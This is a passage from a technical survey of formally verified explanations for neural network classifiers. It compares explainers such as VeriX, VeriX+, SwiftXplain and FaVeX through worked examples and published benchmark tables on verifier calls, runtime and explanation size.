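| from 2/3 to just below 1 | {x₁, x₂} | {x₁}, {x₂} |
| 1 (full range) | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} | {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} |

Raising ε can only add counterexamples, so a set that suffices at one ε also suffices at every smaller one. The minimal sets can change less predictably. In this example, x₃ alone is an AXp only in a narrow band of ε. At some larger values x₃ is in no AXp, but at full range it is again in at least one.

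### Why small ranges settle ReLUs

If every free feature moves by at most ε, the weighted sum at a neuron in the first hidden layer moves by at most ε times the total of the absolute values of the free features' weights. If the neuron's weighted sum at v is further from zero than that, its ReLU is known in advance to be either always active or always inactive.

In the example, the two sums at v are 2 and −1, and the absolute values of their weights add up to 3 and 2. If all inputs can change, the first ReLU stays active for any ε below 2/3, and the second stays inactive for any ε up to 1/2. At ε = 0.5 the network is a single linear function over the whole allowed range, so the verifier has no cases to consider.

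The effect is larger with many inputs. Suppose a neuron has 784 input pixels, each with a weight of size 0.05, and its sum at v is 3. If every pixel can move by 1, the sum can move by up to 39.2, and the ReLU is probably open. At ε = 0.05, the sum can move by only 1.96, so the ReLU stays on. Later layers also benefit because they receive narrower ranges, although the bounds become less precise with each layer.

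### What a complete verifier does with one call

Both Huang and Marques-Silva and the VeriX team used Marabou, a complete verifier that combines an SMT-style search with linear programming. Its basic loop, as *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes it, is to solve the linear part of the problem, check the ReLUs and split into cases if necessary. Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *Marabou 2.0*, describe the current design, which also computes new bounds each time the search reaches a new case. One call runs roughly as follows:

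1. **Bound.** The verifier computes a range for every neuron from the ranges of the features. Any ReLU whose sum stays on one side of zero becomes an ordinary linear equation. If the bounds already rule out another class, the call ends here.
2. **Solve.** For each open ReLU, the verifier keeps only linear conditions, for example that the output is at least 0 and at least the sum. If these have no solution, there is no counterexample. If they have a solution that also obeys every ReLU exactly, it is a counterexample.
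3. **Split.** If the solution breaks some ReLU, the verifier picks an open ReLU, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases and returns to the first step for each. A proof requires ruling out every case, but a single counterexample ends the search.

Over the full range, the bounds do not settle the call that frees x₂ and x₃ while x₁ = 1, as the interval method showed. The linear conditions require the second ReLU's output, r, to lie between 0 and 1 and to be at least x₃ − x₂. The solver may then return x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 and r = 1, which makes f = 0. But the real ReLU outputs 0 for that input, so this is not a counterexample, and the verifier splits the ReLU into "off" and "on" cases. Only the "on" case contains a counterexample, which is the same one found earlier, (1, 0, 1).

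At ε = 0.8, the same call ends at the first step. The first ReLU outputs at least 1.2 and the second at most 0.6, so f is at least 0.6.

Before splitting, Marabou 2.0 adds up how far the current solution violates the ReLUs and searches for a solution that brings this total to zero. When it does split, it prefers the ReLU that affects the total most. Each split only tightens bounds on existing variables, so the solver does not have to rebuild its equations. Wu, Isac and colleagues found that this change cut the simplex engine's runtime by more than half.

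Marabou can also produce a proof when it finds no counterexample. The proof is a tree of cases, each ending in a linear equation that the variables' bounds make impossible. A separate program checks the proof, which addresses the worry about rounding in MILP results. In 2024, however, proof production did not yet work with some of Marabou's features, such as parallel solving.

According to Huang and Marques-Silva, an explainer needs a verifier that allows individual features to be fixed, reports only genuine counterexamples, and finds one whenever one exists. The last condition fails if a call runs out of time. The explainer then keeps the feature fixed as a precaution, so the result is still a weak AXp but may contain unnecessary features.

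### 300 ReLUs with five inputs

Huang and Marques-Silva tested this approach on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network has five inputs, five classes and six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. For each of three random inputs per network, they computed one AXp at ε = 0.05 and one at ε = 0.1, on normalised features. Each AXp took five calls, each limited to 4,800 seconds, on a two-core machine with 8 GB of memory. Their published results for the 135 runs at each ε add up as follows.

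| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per explanation | 27 s | 494 s |
| Slowest explanation | 17,220 s | 16,505 s |
| Runs longer than an hour | 5 | 32 |
| Runs with at least one timeout | 6 | 29 |
| Runs with an empty result | 63 | 30 |

Huang and Marques-Silva put the earlier limit at "a few tens" of ReLUs, or about 20, so 300 is more than a tenfold increase. But these networks have only five inputs, compared with 784 for an MNIST image, and the guarantee covers only a small neighbourhood of v. At ε = 0.05, almost half the runs found that no feature had to be fixed. In those runs, the verifier had proved the network robust around v, which is useful to know but does not identify any feature as a reason.

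Doubling ε made the median run 18 times as long. But one network took longer at the smaller ε, with 17,220 seconds at 0.05 and 5,623 at 0.1. Huang and Marques-Silva point out that the number of freed features also affects the running time, and the loop had freed four features at 0.05 but three at 0.1. One pair of results cannot be right as printed, because the AXp is empty at 0.1 but has two features at 0.05.

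### VeriX: thousands of inputs, but few ReLUs

VeriX runs the deletion loop on images, with Marabou answering the calls and a limit of 300 seconds for each. It first measures how much changing each pixel alone affects the network's score, then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. Its main tests used three small networks:

- For MNIST, the network had two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs and was 92.26% accurate.
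- For German traffic signs, at 32 × 32 pixels in colour, it had two small convolutional layers without ReLUs and then a layer of 20 ReLUs. It was 93.83% accurate on the ten most common signs.
- For aircraft taxiing, it had layers of 20 and 10 ReLUs. From a greyscale camera image of 27 × 54 pixels, it estimated how far the aircraft was from the centreline, with an average error of 0.824 metres. This output is a number, so the explanation guarantees that it moves by no more than a chosen amount.

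At ε = 5%, an MNIST explanation took 175 seconds on average and kept 181 of the 784 pixels. At ε = 0.5%, a traffic-sign explanation took 854 seconds and kept 357 of 1,024 pixels. Freeing the pixels in random order was slightly faster, but the MNIST explanations then kept 294 pixels.

Wu, Wu and Barrett also ran three standard designs on all three tasks at ε = 3%. The times are average seconds per explanation.

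| Network | ReLUs | MNIST | Taxiing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 161 | 115 | 675 |
| Two layers of 30 | 60 | 616 | 387 | 1,830 |
| Two convolutional layers, then one layer of 20 | 20 | 4,957 | 8,815 | 12,935 |

Tripling the number of ReLUs made explanations take about three to four times as long, far less than in the worst case, where the time doubles with every added ReLU. The number of ReLUs is an incomplete measure of difficulty, though. On MNIST, the convolutional network took 31 times as long as the other network with 20 ReLUs. Its convolutional layers have no ReLUs but add thousands of variables and equations, which probably slows every call.

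Individual solver calls took between 0.013 and 2.6 seconds on average, but the total times are long because there are so many calls. Each pixel needs its own check, and a classifier's check has to rule out every other class. The later VeriX+ reduces the number of calls.

With a complete verifier, VeriX handled networks with not many more neurons than the 15 to 20 of the 2018 image experiments, but with ten classes instead of two and up to 3,072 input values instead of 784. Explainers thus went from tens to hundreds of ReLUs on networks with very few inputs. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) still gives 20 to 60 ReLUs as the range in which explainers can guarantee that no feature is redundant, and says that larger models with many inputs get only explanations without this guarantee.

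VeriX can also use DeepPoly, an incomplete verifier that computes bounds but never splits. Replacing the complete verifier with DeepPoly made the explanations only 8% larger on traffic signs at ε = 0.5%, but 83% larger on MNIST at ε = 5%, where they grew from 181 to 331 pixels. This is some evidence that splitting helps little when the input ranges are small. Wu, Wu and Barrett attribute the difference to the values of ε, although the networks also differed.

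With DeepPoly, VeriX could also explain much larger networks. It took 1,841 seconds per image for an MNIST network with 50,960 ReLUs, and 8,770 seconds for a traffic-sign network with 106,416. These explanations are weak AXps, and nobody knows how many of their pixels are unnecessary.

Wu, Wu and Barrett compared VeriX with Anchors, which took 13 seconds per MNIST image and kept 495 pixels. They tested the Anchors explanations by overlaying parts of other images, and only 37 of 100 remained valid under 1,000 such changes. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but that figure refers to its proof for changes of at most ε. Overlaying another image can change a pixel by far more than ε, so the two figures measure different things.

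### How much does a small ε explain?

A distance-restricted AXp is guaranteed to hold only for inputs within distance ε of the one being explained. If a model refuses a loan and the AXp at ε = 0.05 contains only income, a slightly different age cannot reverse the refusal, but a very different age might. Marques-Silva describes this as trading the global validity of explanations for the ability to use existing robustness tools.

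If ε is too small, the explanation may be empty. On one handwritten 0, VeriX found that no pixel needed to be fixed at ε = 1%. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with two features and the input (0, 1), where the class changes once x₁ reaches about 0.695. The AXp is empty at ε = 0.5, so it does not show that x₁ matters. At ε = 0.7 and every larger ε, the AXp is {x₁}, so in this case a moderate bound already gives the unrestricted answer.

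Izza and Marques-Silva also prove that any classifier with real-valued features and more than one class has inputs at which an arbitrarily small change alters the class. No ε, however small, can therefore guarantee robustness around every input. They searched 13 binarized image networks, with 1,100 to 6,244 neurons, for two neighbouring inputs with different classes, and the solver found a pair in each network in under three minutes. The solver only had to find one pair anywhere, which is usually much easier than proving that none exists around a given image.

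Wu, Wu and Barrett reply that explanations covering every possible input are neither necessary nor realistic. Without a bound, the loop may keep many pixels only because of images that look like random noise. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) found that explanations do grow when the bound is removed, in a test on heart-disease data with neural additive models, which add up the outputs of small networks that each use only some of the features. Going from ε = 0.1 to the full range of the training data raised the average explanation from 29.1% to 61.2% of the features, and the average time from 130.5 to 303.0 seconds. But a standard greedy explainer took about as long in both settings, and solved 51 of 61 cases without the bound against 48 with it, so the results only partly support the paper's conclusion that removing the bound makes the problem harder for every method.

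The right ε depends on which changes matter to the user. A 5% change in a pixel's brightness is hardly visible, but 5% of an income range could be a large sum. A small ε also excludes some realistic changes. Shifting a digit sideways by one pixel can turn individual pixels from black to white, which only a very large ε allows. Wu, Wu and Barrett suggest computing explanations for several values of ε and colouring each pixel by the largest ε at which it stays free. This shows much more than a single AXp but requires running the loop again for each value.

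### Rules instead of a distance

Another way to exclude unrealistic inputs is to state which combinations of features are impossible, such as a retired applicant aged 12. Marques-Silva mentions recent work that infers such rules from data and takes them into account in explanations. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring these rules can greatly increase the number of redundant AXps. Rules can exclude impossible inputs while keeping distant ones, but they do not necessarily narrow each feature's range, so they may settle far fewer ReLUs than a small ε does.

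*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* uses rules of this kind, which limit which states can follow each other, for networks that choose a sequence of actions. In one test, an agent moves across a grid for up to 14 steps, with eight features describing each state, for a total of up to 112 features. In the other, a robot called TurtleBot navigates for up to eight steps, with nine features per state. An explanation has to fix enough features across all the steps to guarantee the whole sequence of actions.

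The obvious method gives the verifier one copy of the network for every step. A faster method goes through the steps in order, freeing features in the current state while keeping all later states fixed. If any action can then change, the current step's action must change too, so each verifier call needs only one copy of the network.

Among the runs that finished in the grid test, this reduced the average time from 304 seconds to about one second. A third method explained each step separately and ignored the rules. It was just as fast, but its explanations kept 34 features on average, compared with 18 when the explainer used the rules. Most of the speedup therefore came from avoiding extra copies of the network, and the rules mainly made the explanations shorter.

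## Cutting the number and cost of verifier calls

VeriX needs minutes for a network with only 20 ReLUs, mainly because it makes at least one verifier call for every pixel. Later explainers make fewer or faster calls but keep the same guarantee, because they still free a feature only after the verifier has proved that the prediction can't change. A bad guess about which calls to make can therefore waste time or lead to a longer AXp, but it can't make the explanation false.

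### Which features to try first

The deletion loop finds an AXp whatever order it tests the features in, but some orders give a longer one. In the earlier yes/no classifier, where {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} are both AXps, an explainer that tests x₁ first frees it and must then keep x₂ and x₃. If it tests x₂ and x₃ first, it frees both and keeps only x₁.

VeriX starts with the pixels that affect the network's confidence least when they are set to zero or their brightness is inverted. In *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced this ranking in their tool VeriX+, because the effect of such a drastic change poorly predicts the effect of a change of at most ε. VeriX+ lets one pixel vary by up to ε, holds all the others at their values in v, and propagates these ranges through the network, either as plain intervals or with a tighter method called CROWN.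 This gives a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. VeriX+ tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first, because they can lower the score least on their own.

In the worked example, where f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₃ − x₂) and v = (1, 1, 0), freeing x₁, x₂ or x₃ alone over its full range gives lower bounds on f of 0, 1 and 2 respectively. The order, from highest bound to lowest, would therefore be x₃, x₂, x₁. Computing these bounds requires no case splits, and VeriX+ does it for all pixels in parallel.

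On a convolutional network for traffic signs, the new order reduced the average AXp from 569 to 356 of 1,024 pixels. On MNIST the gain was only about 4% to 5%. In an earlier version of the same work, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) suspect that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible.

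In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban changed the ranking again for their algorithm, FaVeX. They ranked pixels by a bound on the predicted class's lead over its closest rival, instead of a bound on its score alone. A pixel that lowers every class's score equally is harmless, because it reduces the predicted class's score without changing its lead. They compared the rankings on networks with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, leaving the rest of FaVeX unchanged. The table gives the average number of pixels kept.

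| Order | MNIST (784 pixels) | Traffic signs (1,024) | CIFAR-10 (1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 94 | 852 | 311 |
| VeriX+ | 77 | 290 | 223 |
| FaVeX, interval bounds | 83 | 287 | 221 |
| FaVeX, tighter bounds | 102 | 287 | 204 |

Ranking by bounds made a large difference on traffic signs, where it also cut the time from 117 seconds to between 25 and 30. The choice of bound mattered much less, and tighter bounds gave the worst result on MNIST. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2024) also tried importance scores from LIME in *Distance-Restricted Explanations*. They found that VeriX's ranking was faster to compute and often led to smaller explanations.

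All these rankings are based on one feature at a time, so they can miss interactions between features. In the yes/no classifier above, changing any single feature leaves the answer at yes, so such a ranking gives no basis for preferring the order that ends with one feature over the order that ends with two.

### Binary search over batches

With a good order, the explainer can free long runs of features near the front of the list, so testing them one by one wastes verifier calls. VeriX+ splits the ordered list in half and checks whether it can free the entire first half at once. If so, it checks the second half the same way. If it can't free a half all at once, it splits that half again, down to single features if necessary.

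This gives the same AXp as the plain loop, as long as the verifier answers every call. If a batch can vary without changing the class, any part of it can too, so the plain loop would have freed each of its features in turn. A batch that fails contains at least one feature that the plain loop would have kept.

Suppose there are 16 features and only the last one has to stay fixed. The calls go as follows:

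| Call | Batch tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | free |
| 2 | 9–16 | counterexample |
| 3 | 9–12 | free |
| 4 | 13–16 | counterexample |
| 5 | 13–14 | free |
| 6 | 15–16 | counterexample |
| 7 | 15 | free |
| 8 | 16 | counterexample, so it stays fixed |

That is half as many calls as the plain loop. With 1,024 features, the same situation takes 20 calls instead of 1,024. If no feature has to stay fixed, two calls are enough for a list of any length.

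Binary search makes the most calls when the AXp contains every feature, because all the batch tests then fail. Two features take two calls, and each doubling of the list doubles the number of calls and adds one more, for the failed test of the first half. The total is therefore 3m/2 − 1 calls for m features when m is a power of two. For 1,024 pixels that makes 1,535 calls, about 50% more than the plain loop. Binary search saves calls when the explanation is short, and a good traversal order helps by shortening the AXp and by moving the features that matter towards the end of the list.

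### QuickXplain

VeriX+ can also use QuickXplain, an algorithm that Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding small sets of conflicting constraints. If the features in the first half cannot all be freed, QuickXplain tests the second half before splitting the first, unlike the binary search. If the second half can be freed, QuickXplain frees all of it before returning to the first. This changes the order in which features are freed, so the AXp can differ from the one the plain loop finds.

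For m features, QuickXplain makes about log₂ m + 1 calls at best and 2(m − 1) at worst, which is 11 and 2,046 calls for 1,024 pixels. With VeriX's order, QuickXplain reduced the AXp on the convolutional traffic-sign network from 569 to 506 pixels, but took 466 seconds, compared with 394 for binary search. With the bound-based order, the AXp shrank by only half a pixel on average, and the time rose from 251 to 330 seconds.

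Huang and Marques-Silva adapted QuickXplain to neural networks in 2023, and Wu and colleagues later removed some redundant calls from that version. When both halves have failed and one of them is a single feature, that feature must be in the AXp, so it doesn't need to be tested again. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, this cut the average number of calls from 761 to 511 without changing the explanations.

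Their call counts also show that QuickXplain saves fewer calls when the AXp keeps a larger share of the pixels. On a convolutional MNIST network, QuickXplain needed 211 calls for AXps of 82 pixels on average, about a quarter of the plain loop's 784 calls. On a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the AXps had 489 pixels and QuickXplain needed 985 calls, barely fewer than the plain loop's 1,024. It used between two and 2.6 calls per kept pixel on all six networks, so it saves little or nothing when an AXp keeps half the pixels or more.

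### The likeliest rival first

With ten classes, one verifier call can involve nine comparisons, each with a different rival class. The explainer needs a proof for all nine to free a feature, but one counterexample is enough to keep it. VeriX+ therefore starts with the rival that has the highest score for the original input, since the prediction can usually be changed to that class most easily.

The order of the rival classes makes no difference to a successful proof, so the benefit should grow with the share of features that stay fixed. The published times fit this. The ranking saved 9% of the time on the convolutional MNIST network, where VeriX's pixel order keeps 13% of the pixels, and 36% on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where it keeps 65%. The ranking has no effect when there are only two classes or when the output is a single number.

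This asymmetry probably also explains why batches save time even when they save hardly any calls. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, QuickXplain took 482 seconds and the plain loop took 1,153, with the same traversal order and ranking of rivals. The plain loop needs a separate proof against nine rivals for every pixel it frees. With batches, one such proof can free many pixels, and more of the remaining calls end at the first counterexample.

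### What VeriX+ gained overall

Wu and colleagues tested all these techniques on six image networks, with Marabou as the verifier, on a workstation with 32 GB of memory. They used the first 100 test images for each network, leaving out images where no pixel had to stay fixed. The limit ε was 5% for MNIST and 1% for the others. The VeriX+ columns use binary search, the bound-based order and the ranking of rivals.

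| Network | Pixels kept, VeriX | Pixels kept, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 | 180 | 92 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 | 101 | 439 | 42 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 529 | 334 | 615 | 150 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 | 356 | 1,898 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 | 466 | 438 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 554 | 1,617 | 371 |

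The paper's abstract gives the best result for each measure, a 38% reduction in explanation size on a traffic-sign network and a 90% reduction in time on an MNIST network. The smallest improvements were 4% in size and 45% in time.

For the convolutional traffic-sign network, ranking the rivals cut the time from 1,898 seconds to 1,313. Adding binary search made the largest cut, to 394 seconds, and adding the new traversal order reduced the time to 251.

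Even with these changes, the networks were no bigger than those in the VeriX tests. Wu and colleagues report that each had only 20 ReLUs and that they used the same two designs. Accuracy on the traffic signs was between 86% and 90%.

Comparisons with older papers also need care. VeriX averaged 92 seconds on MNIST in these tests but 175 seconds in its original paper, with the same network shape and ε. The newer machine and software probably account for much of the difference.

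VeriX+ also explained two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One classified film reviews as positive or negative. Binary search reduced the average time from 161 to 31 seconds, and the bound-based order shortened the AXp from 20 to 15 tokens (words or parts of words) but raised the time to 37 seconds. Wu and colleagues chose reviews of more than 500 tokens and excluded those whose explanations had 50 tokens or more, so these averages cover only long reviews with short explanations.

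### Running calls in parallel

The plain loop is hard to spread over several processors because each call depends on the result of the one before. Izza and colleagues got around this by starting from dichotomic search, another form of binary search. It looks for one feature that must stay fixed, settles every feature after it in the list, and then searches what remains.

On a single processor, this is a poor method for images. If the AXp has k features, the search takes roughly k log₂ m calls, and k is often in the hundreds. Wu and colleagues counted 3,826 calls per explanation on their fully connected traffic-sign network, almost four times as many as the plain loop. Izza and colleagues report that the search always made more calls than there were pixels.

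The parallel algorithm SwiftXplain cuts the list of features at up to as many points as there are processors. For each cut, one processor checks whether all the features after it can be free while all those before it stay fixed. The feature that matters lies between the two neighboring cuts where the result changes from "counterexample" to "no counterexample". With 60 processors and 1,024 features, the first round narrows the search to about 17 features and the second finds the right one. Ordinary binary search would need about ten calls in sequence.

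Two rounds per kept feature would still be slow for an AXp with hundreds of pixels. Once fewer than 75% of the features remain undecided, SwiftXplain therefore assigns up to 60 of them to separate processors, and each processor tests freeing only its own feature. If all 60 calls find a counterexample, all 60 features belong in the AXp, and the algorithm fixes them in one round. If several calls find no counterexample, it can free only one of those features, because features that can each be free on their own may not be free together, as with x₁ and x₂ in the yes/no classifier.

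Izza and colleagues explained 25 random images per network. The plain loop ran on two processor cores and SwiftXplain on 60, with a limit of four hours per image. They replaced Marabou, which could not handle the larger networks, with the complete verifier MN-BaB. Each "round" in the table is a set of parallel calls.

| Network | Plain loop: calls | Plain loop: seconds | SwiftXplain: rounds | SwiftXplain: seconds | Pixels kept |
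|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, dense | 1,024 | 63 | 54 | 12 | 447 |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 1,024 | 65 | 74 | 16 | 313 |
| Traffic signs, large convolutional | – | over 4 hours | 45 | 4,449 | 174 |
| MNIST, small dense | 784 | 220 | 111 | 85 | 180 |
| MNIST, dense | 784 | 151 | 183 | 137 | 229 |
| MNIST, convolutional | – | over 4 hours | 52 | 5,133 | 116 |

The largest networks that SwiftXplain explained had about 10,000 neurons for MNIST and 95,000 for traffic signs, far more than the 20 ReLUs of VeriX+. SwiftXplain shortens the wait for an explanation without reducing the total computation. With 30 times as many cores, it was between 1.1 and about five times as fast on the networks that both methods could handle. Explaining one image on the largest traffic-sign network took 74 minutes on 60 cores, or about 74 core-hours.

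De Palma and colleagues point out that those explanations may also contain unnecessary pixels. The value of ε also varied between networks, from 0.003 to 0.15 on MNIST, so differences in time between the table's rows can't be attributed to size alone.

### FaVeX: reusing the previous call

Two consecutive calls in the deletion loop use the same network and input, and often differ only in that one more feature is free. But most explainers start every call from scratch. FaVeX reuses two things from the previous call and also changes when the explainer uses batches.

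FaVeX saves the cases, or leaves, that the verifier ends up with after splitting ReLUs (a method known as branch and bound). The next call starts from these leaves, so the verifier doesn't have to work out again which splits are useful. This is safe because the leaves together cover every combination of "on" and "off" ReLUs, whatever range the inputs have. The verifier only has to compute new bounds for each leaf and split further where they are too weak.

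Saving too many leaves can slow down the next verifier call, so FaVeX discards them above a set limit. De Palma and colleagues found that the exact limit hardly matters. On traffic signs, an explanation took 41 seconds with a limit of 25 leaves, 29 seconds with a limit of 500 and 30 seconds with no limit.

FaVeX also reuses the input at which the last search for a counterexample ended. Even if that search failed, this input is usually close to the decision boundary. In the next call, FaVeX keeps the previously freed features at their values from this input and varies only the newly freed one.

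The worked example shows why this is effective. With x₁ fixed at 1 and only x₂ free, the output never falls below 1, and a search for the lowest value ends at (1, 0, 0). The next call also frees x₃. FaVeX would leave x₂ at 0 and vary only x₃, which leads to the counterexample (1, 0, 1). A search over both features might also find it, but has a larger space to cover. In practice, FaVeX first runs one quick search over all the free features. If that fails, it runs 128 narrow searches in parallel on a GPU. It runs the full verifier only if these also fail, because a failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists.

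The last change is in how FaVeX uses batches. It starts with binary search and gives each batch only a tenth of the time limit for a single feature. Once the search narrows to one feature and the verifier can't free it, FaVeX stops using batches and tests the remaining features one by one. By then most of the easy features are free, and most further batch tests would fail.

De Palma and colleagues ran every method on the same verifier, a branch-and-bound framework called OVAL, to isolate the effect of the algorithm. The tests used one GPU and six processor cores, and each column of the table covers 100 images. Each row adds one technique to the row above, except that binary search replaces the plain loop. Times are average seconds per explanation.

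| Method | MNIST, 20 ReLUs | Traffic signs, 20 ReLUs | MNIST, 100 ReLUs | Traffic signs, 100 ReLUs | CIFAR-10, 100 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 183 | 518 | 243 | 688 | 468 |
| Binary search | 65 | 345 | 146 | 477 | 198 |
| + saved leaves | – | – | – | 275 | 111 |
| + narrow counterexample search | 26 | 56 | 58 | 55 | 25 |
| + return to single features (FaVeX) | 21 | 26 | 48 | 30 | 14 |

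The dashes mark networks where a MILP solver answered the hard calls directly, so there were no leaves to save. On the traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, FaVeX was 23 times as fast as the plain loop and 16 times as fast as binary search. The narrow search for counterexamples gave the largest speedup, a factor of five. This makes sense because the explanations keep 287 pixels, and the explainer has to find a counterexample for each one.

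### Are the explanations minimal?

A pixel that stays fixed only because of a timeout may be unnecessary. De Palma and colleagues do not report the number of timeouts for these small networks, but the running times give an upper bound.

For traffic signs with 100 ReLUs, FaVeX took about 3,050 seconds to explain all 100 images. The limit for a single-feature call appears to have been 300 seconds, so at most ten such calls can have timed out, compared with about 28,700 pixels in the explanations. At least 90 of the 100 explanations must therefore be minimal, up to the numerical precision of the solvers. If the limit was instead 60 seconds, as for the larger networks, at most 50 calls could have timed out.

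The AXp sizes support the same conclusion. If the verifier had answered every call, all five methods would have returned identical AXps. The average sizes range from 286.99 to 287.02 pixels, a total difference of three pixels over 100 images.

With this, minimal explanations of images reach networks of 100 ReLUs, up from 20 to 60 in earlier work, and take about half a minute each. FaVeX contributed more to the speed than to the size, since the plain loop with the same verifier also handled these networks, in 11 minutes per image. The training may also have helped, because De Palma and colleagues used a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, which tends to narrow the range of each neuron's sum.

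### Savings that disappear on larger networks

De Palma and colleagues ran the same techniques on convolutional networks with up to about 24,600 and 230,000 ReLUs, using a looser type of explanation that allows undecided calls. Reusing saved leaves changed the running time by less than 2% in all four tests. With so many ReLUs, a split that helped in one call is unlikely to help in the next.

Binary search was faster than the plain loop when the explanation kept about 32% of the pixels, but slower at 45%, 58% and 72%, in line with the call counts above. The narrow counterexample search saved 30% to 41% of the time on MNIST and almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Only the return to single features helped in every test, saving 14% to 21%, because it drops binary search when that no longer saves time.

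## Contrastive, enumerated and smallest explanations

The explainers discussed so far return a single AXp. Someone refused a loan may care more about what would have changed the decision, which is a CXp. An auditor may want every explanation, to see whether age appears in any of them, and most readers would prefer the shortest explanation to an arbitrary one. The amount of computation these requests need differs enormously, even on the same network.

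### From one counterexample to a CXp

Finding a weak CXp takes one successful verifier call. The explainer frees every feature and uses the verifier to search for an input with a different class. If the search finds one, the features whose values differ from v form a weak CXp, since changing them changes the class. Running the network once on the new input confirms this, so the result doesn't depend on the verifier being correct. An attack that can find counterexamples but can't prove anything would work equally well.

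The explainer then only has to remove unnecessary features. It fixes one of the changed features at its value in v and checks whether the others can still alter the class. If they can, the feature stays fixed; otherwise, it belongs to the CXp.

In the three-feature example, f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₃ − x₂) at v = (1, 1, 0), the verifier might return (0, 0, 1), where f = −1. All three features differ from v. Fixing x₁ still leaves the counterexample (1, 0, 1), so x₁ stays fixed. If x₂ is fixed as well, f stays at 2 for every value of x₃, so x₂ has to be free. The same test shows that x₃ has to be free, so the CXp is {x₂, x₃}. Fixing x₃ first would have given the CXp {x₁}.

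When computing an AXp, the explainer needs a proof for every feature it frees. For a CXp, a counterexample is enough to discard a feature, and the explainer needs a proof only for each feature it keeps, so short CXps need few proofs.

### CXps for image networks

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) adapts SwiftXplain's parallel search to contrastive explanations (CXps). Its algorithm, SwiftCXp, searches only the pixels that the first counterexample changed.

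The experiment compared SwiftCXp, running 30 processes, with an ordinary binary search that makes one verifier call at a time. Both used the complete verifier MN-BaB and had four hours per image. Times are averages in seconds.

| Network | ε | Pixels changed by first counterexample | Pixels in CXp | Binary search: seconds | Binary search: timeouts | SwiftCXp: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
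| Traffic signs, dense | 0.15 | 99% | 216 | – | 100% | 68 |
| Traffic signs, small convolutional | 0.008 | 99% | 130 | – | 100% | 18 |
| MNIST, small dense | 0.08 | 49% | 66 | 75 | 35% | 91 |
| MNIST, dense | 0.08 | 59% | 186 | 611 | 20% | 588 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.15 | 72% | 572 | – | 100% | 933 |

SwiftCXp explained every image. Binary search timed out on some images, and its averages leave those out, so its times on the two dense MNIST networks look shorter than they should.

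The timeouts on traffic signs are surprising. Finding a CXp of 130 pixels with binary search should take about 1,300 calls, or about six minutes at the 0.28 seconds that SwiftCXp's calls averaged on that network. A few calls are probably extremely slow. SwiftCXp cancels calls that are still running once the other calls have determined the answer, and Izza and Marques-Silva report that this saves a significant amount of time.

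The paper doesn't give network sizes, but its network names match those in the earlier SwiftXplain tests, where the convolutional MNIST network had about 10,000 neurons. In those tests, computing an AXp for that network took 5,133 seconds on 60 cores. That is more than five times as long as a CXp took in this paper, although ε may have differed.

The CXps for this network are hardly readable, because each lists hundreds of pixels that would have to change slightly at the same time. They contain 572 of 784 pixels, about as many as the first counterexample changed, so the search discarded almost none of them.

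### Listing all explanations

No CXp can contain another, but with 20 features there can still be up to 184,756 of them. The same limit applies to AXps.

Izza and Marques-Silva list both AXps and CXps with an algorithm based on MARCO, an older method for analysing contradictory formulas. A SAT solver picks a set of features to free from the sets not yet explored. If freeing them lets the class change, the explainer reduces the set to a CXp and requires every later set to leave at least one of the CXp's features fixed. If the class can't change, the fixed features form a weak AXp. The explainer reduces it to an AXp and requires every later set to free at least one of the AXp's features.

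For the three-feature example, the run could go as follows:

| Proposed free set | Can the class change? | Explanation found | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | yes | CXp {x₁} | fix x₁ |
| x₂, x₃ | yes | CXp {x₂, x₃} | fix x₂ or x₃ |
| x₂ | no | AXp {x₁, x₃} | free x₁ or x₃ |
| x₃ | no | AXp {x₁, x₂} | free x₁ or x₂ |

With x₁ fixed, the last two rules require both x₂ and x₃ to be free, which the second rule forbids. The SAT solver detects the contradiction, so the list is complete.

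Izza and Marques-Silva stopped at 100 CXps per image instead of trying to list them all. This took 253 seconds on average for the small convolutional traffic-sign network and 7,133 seconds for the dense MNIST network. For one traffic sign, the CXps had 59 pixels on average but together involved only 160 different pixels. Because they overlap so heavily, these 100 may be a tiny part of the full list.

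Complete lists exist only for much smaller problems. *Abductive Explanations for Groups of Similar Samples*, an anonymous manuscript, used MARCO and Marabou to find all AXps for networks with two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs and full input ranges. With 10 features, this took an average of 183 seconds per input. The standard deviation was 1,384 seconds, so a few inputs must have taken far longer than the rest. Finding a single AXp took 1.1 to 1.7 seconds on five standard tabular datasets with networks of the same shape.

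An auditor doesn't always need the full list of explanations. Checking whether age alone can change a decision takes only one solver call, with age left free and every other feature fixed, but it is harder to find out whether age appears in any explanation.

### One explanation for several similar inputs

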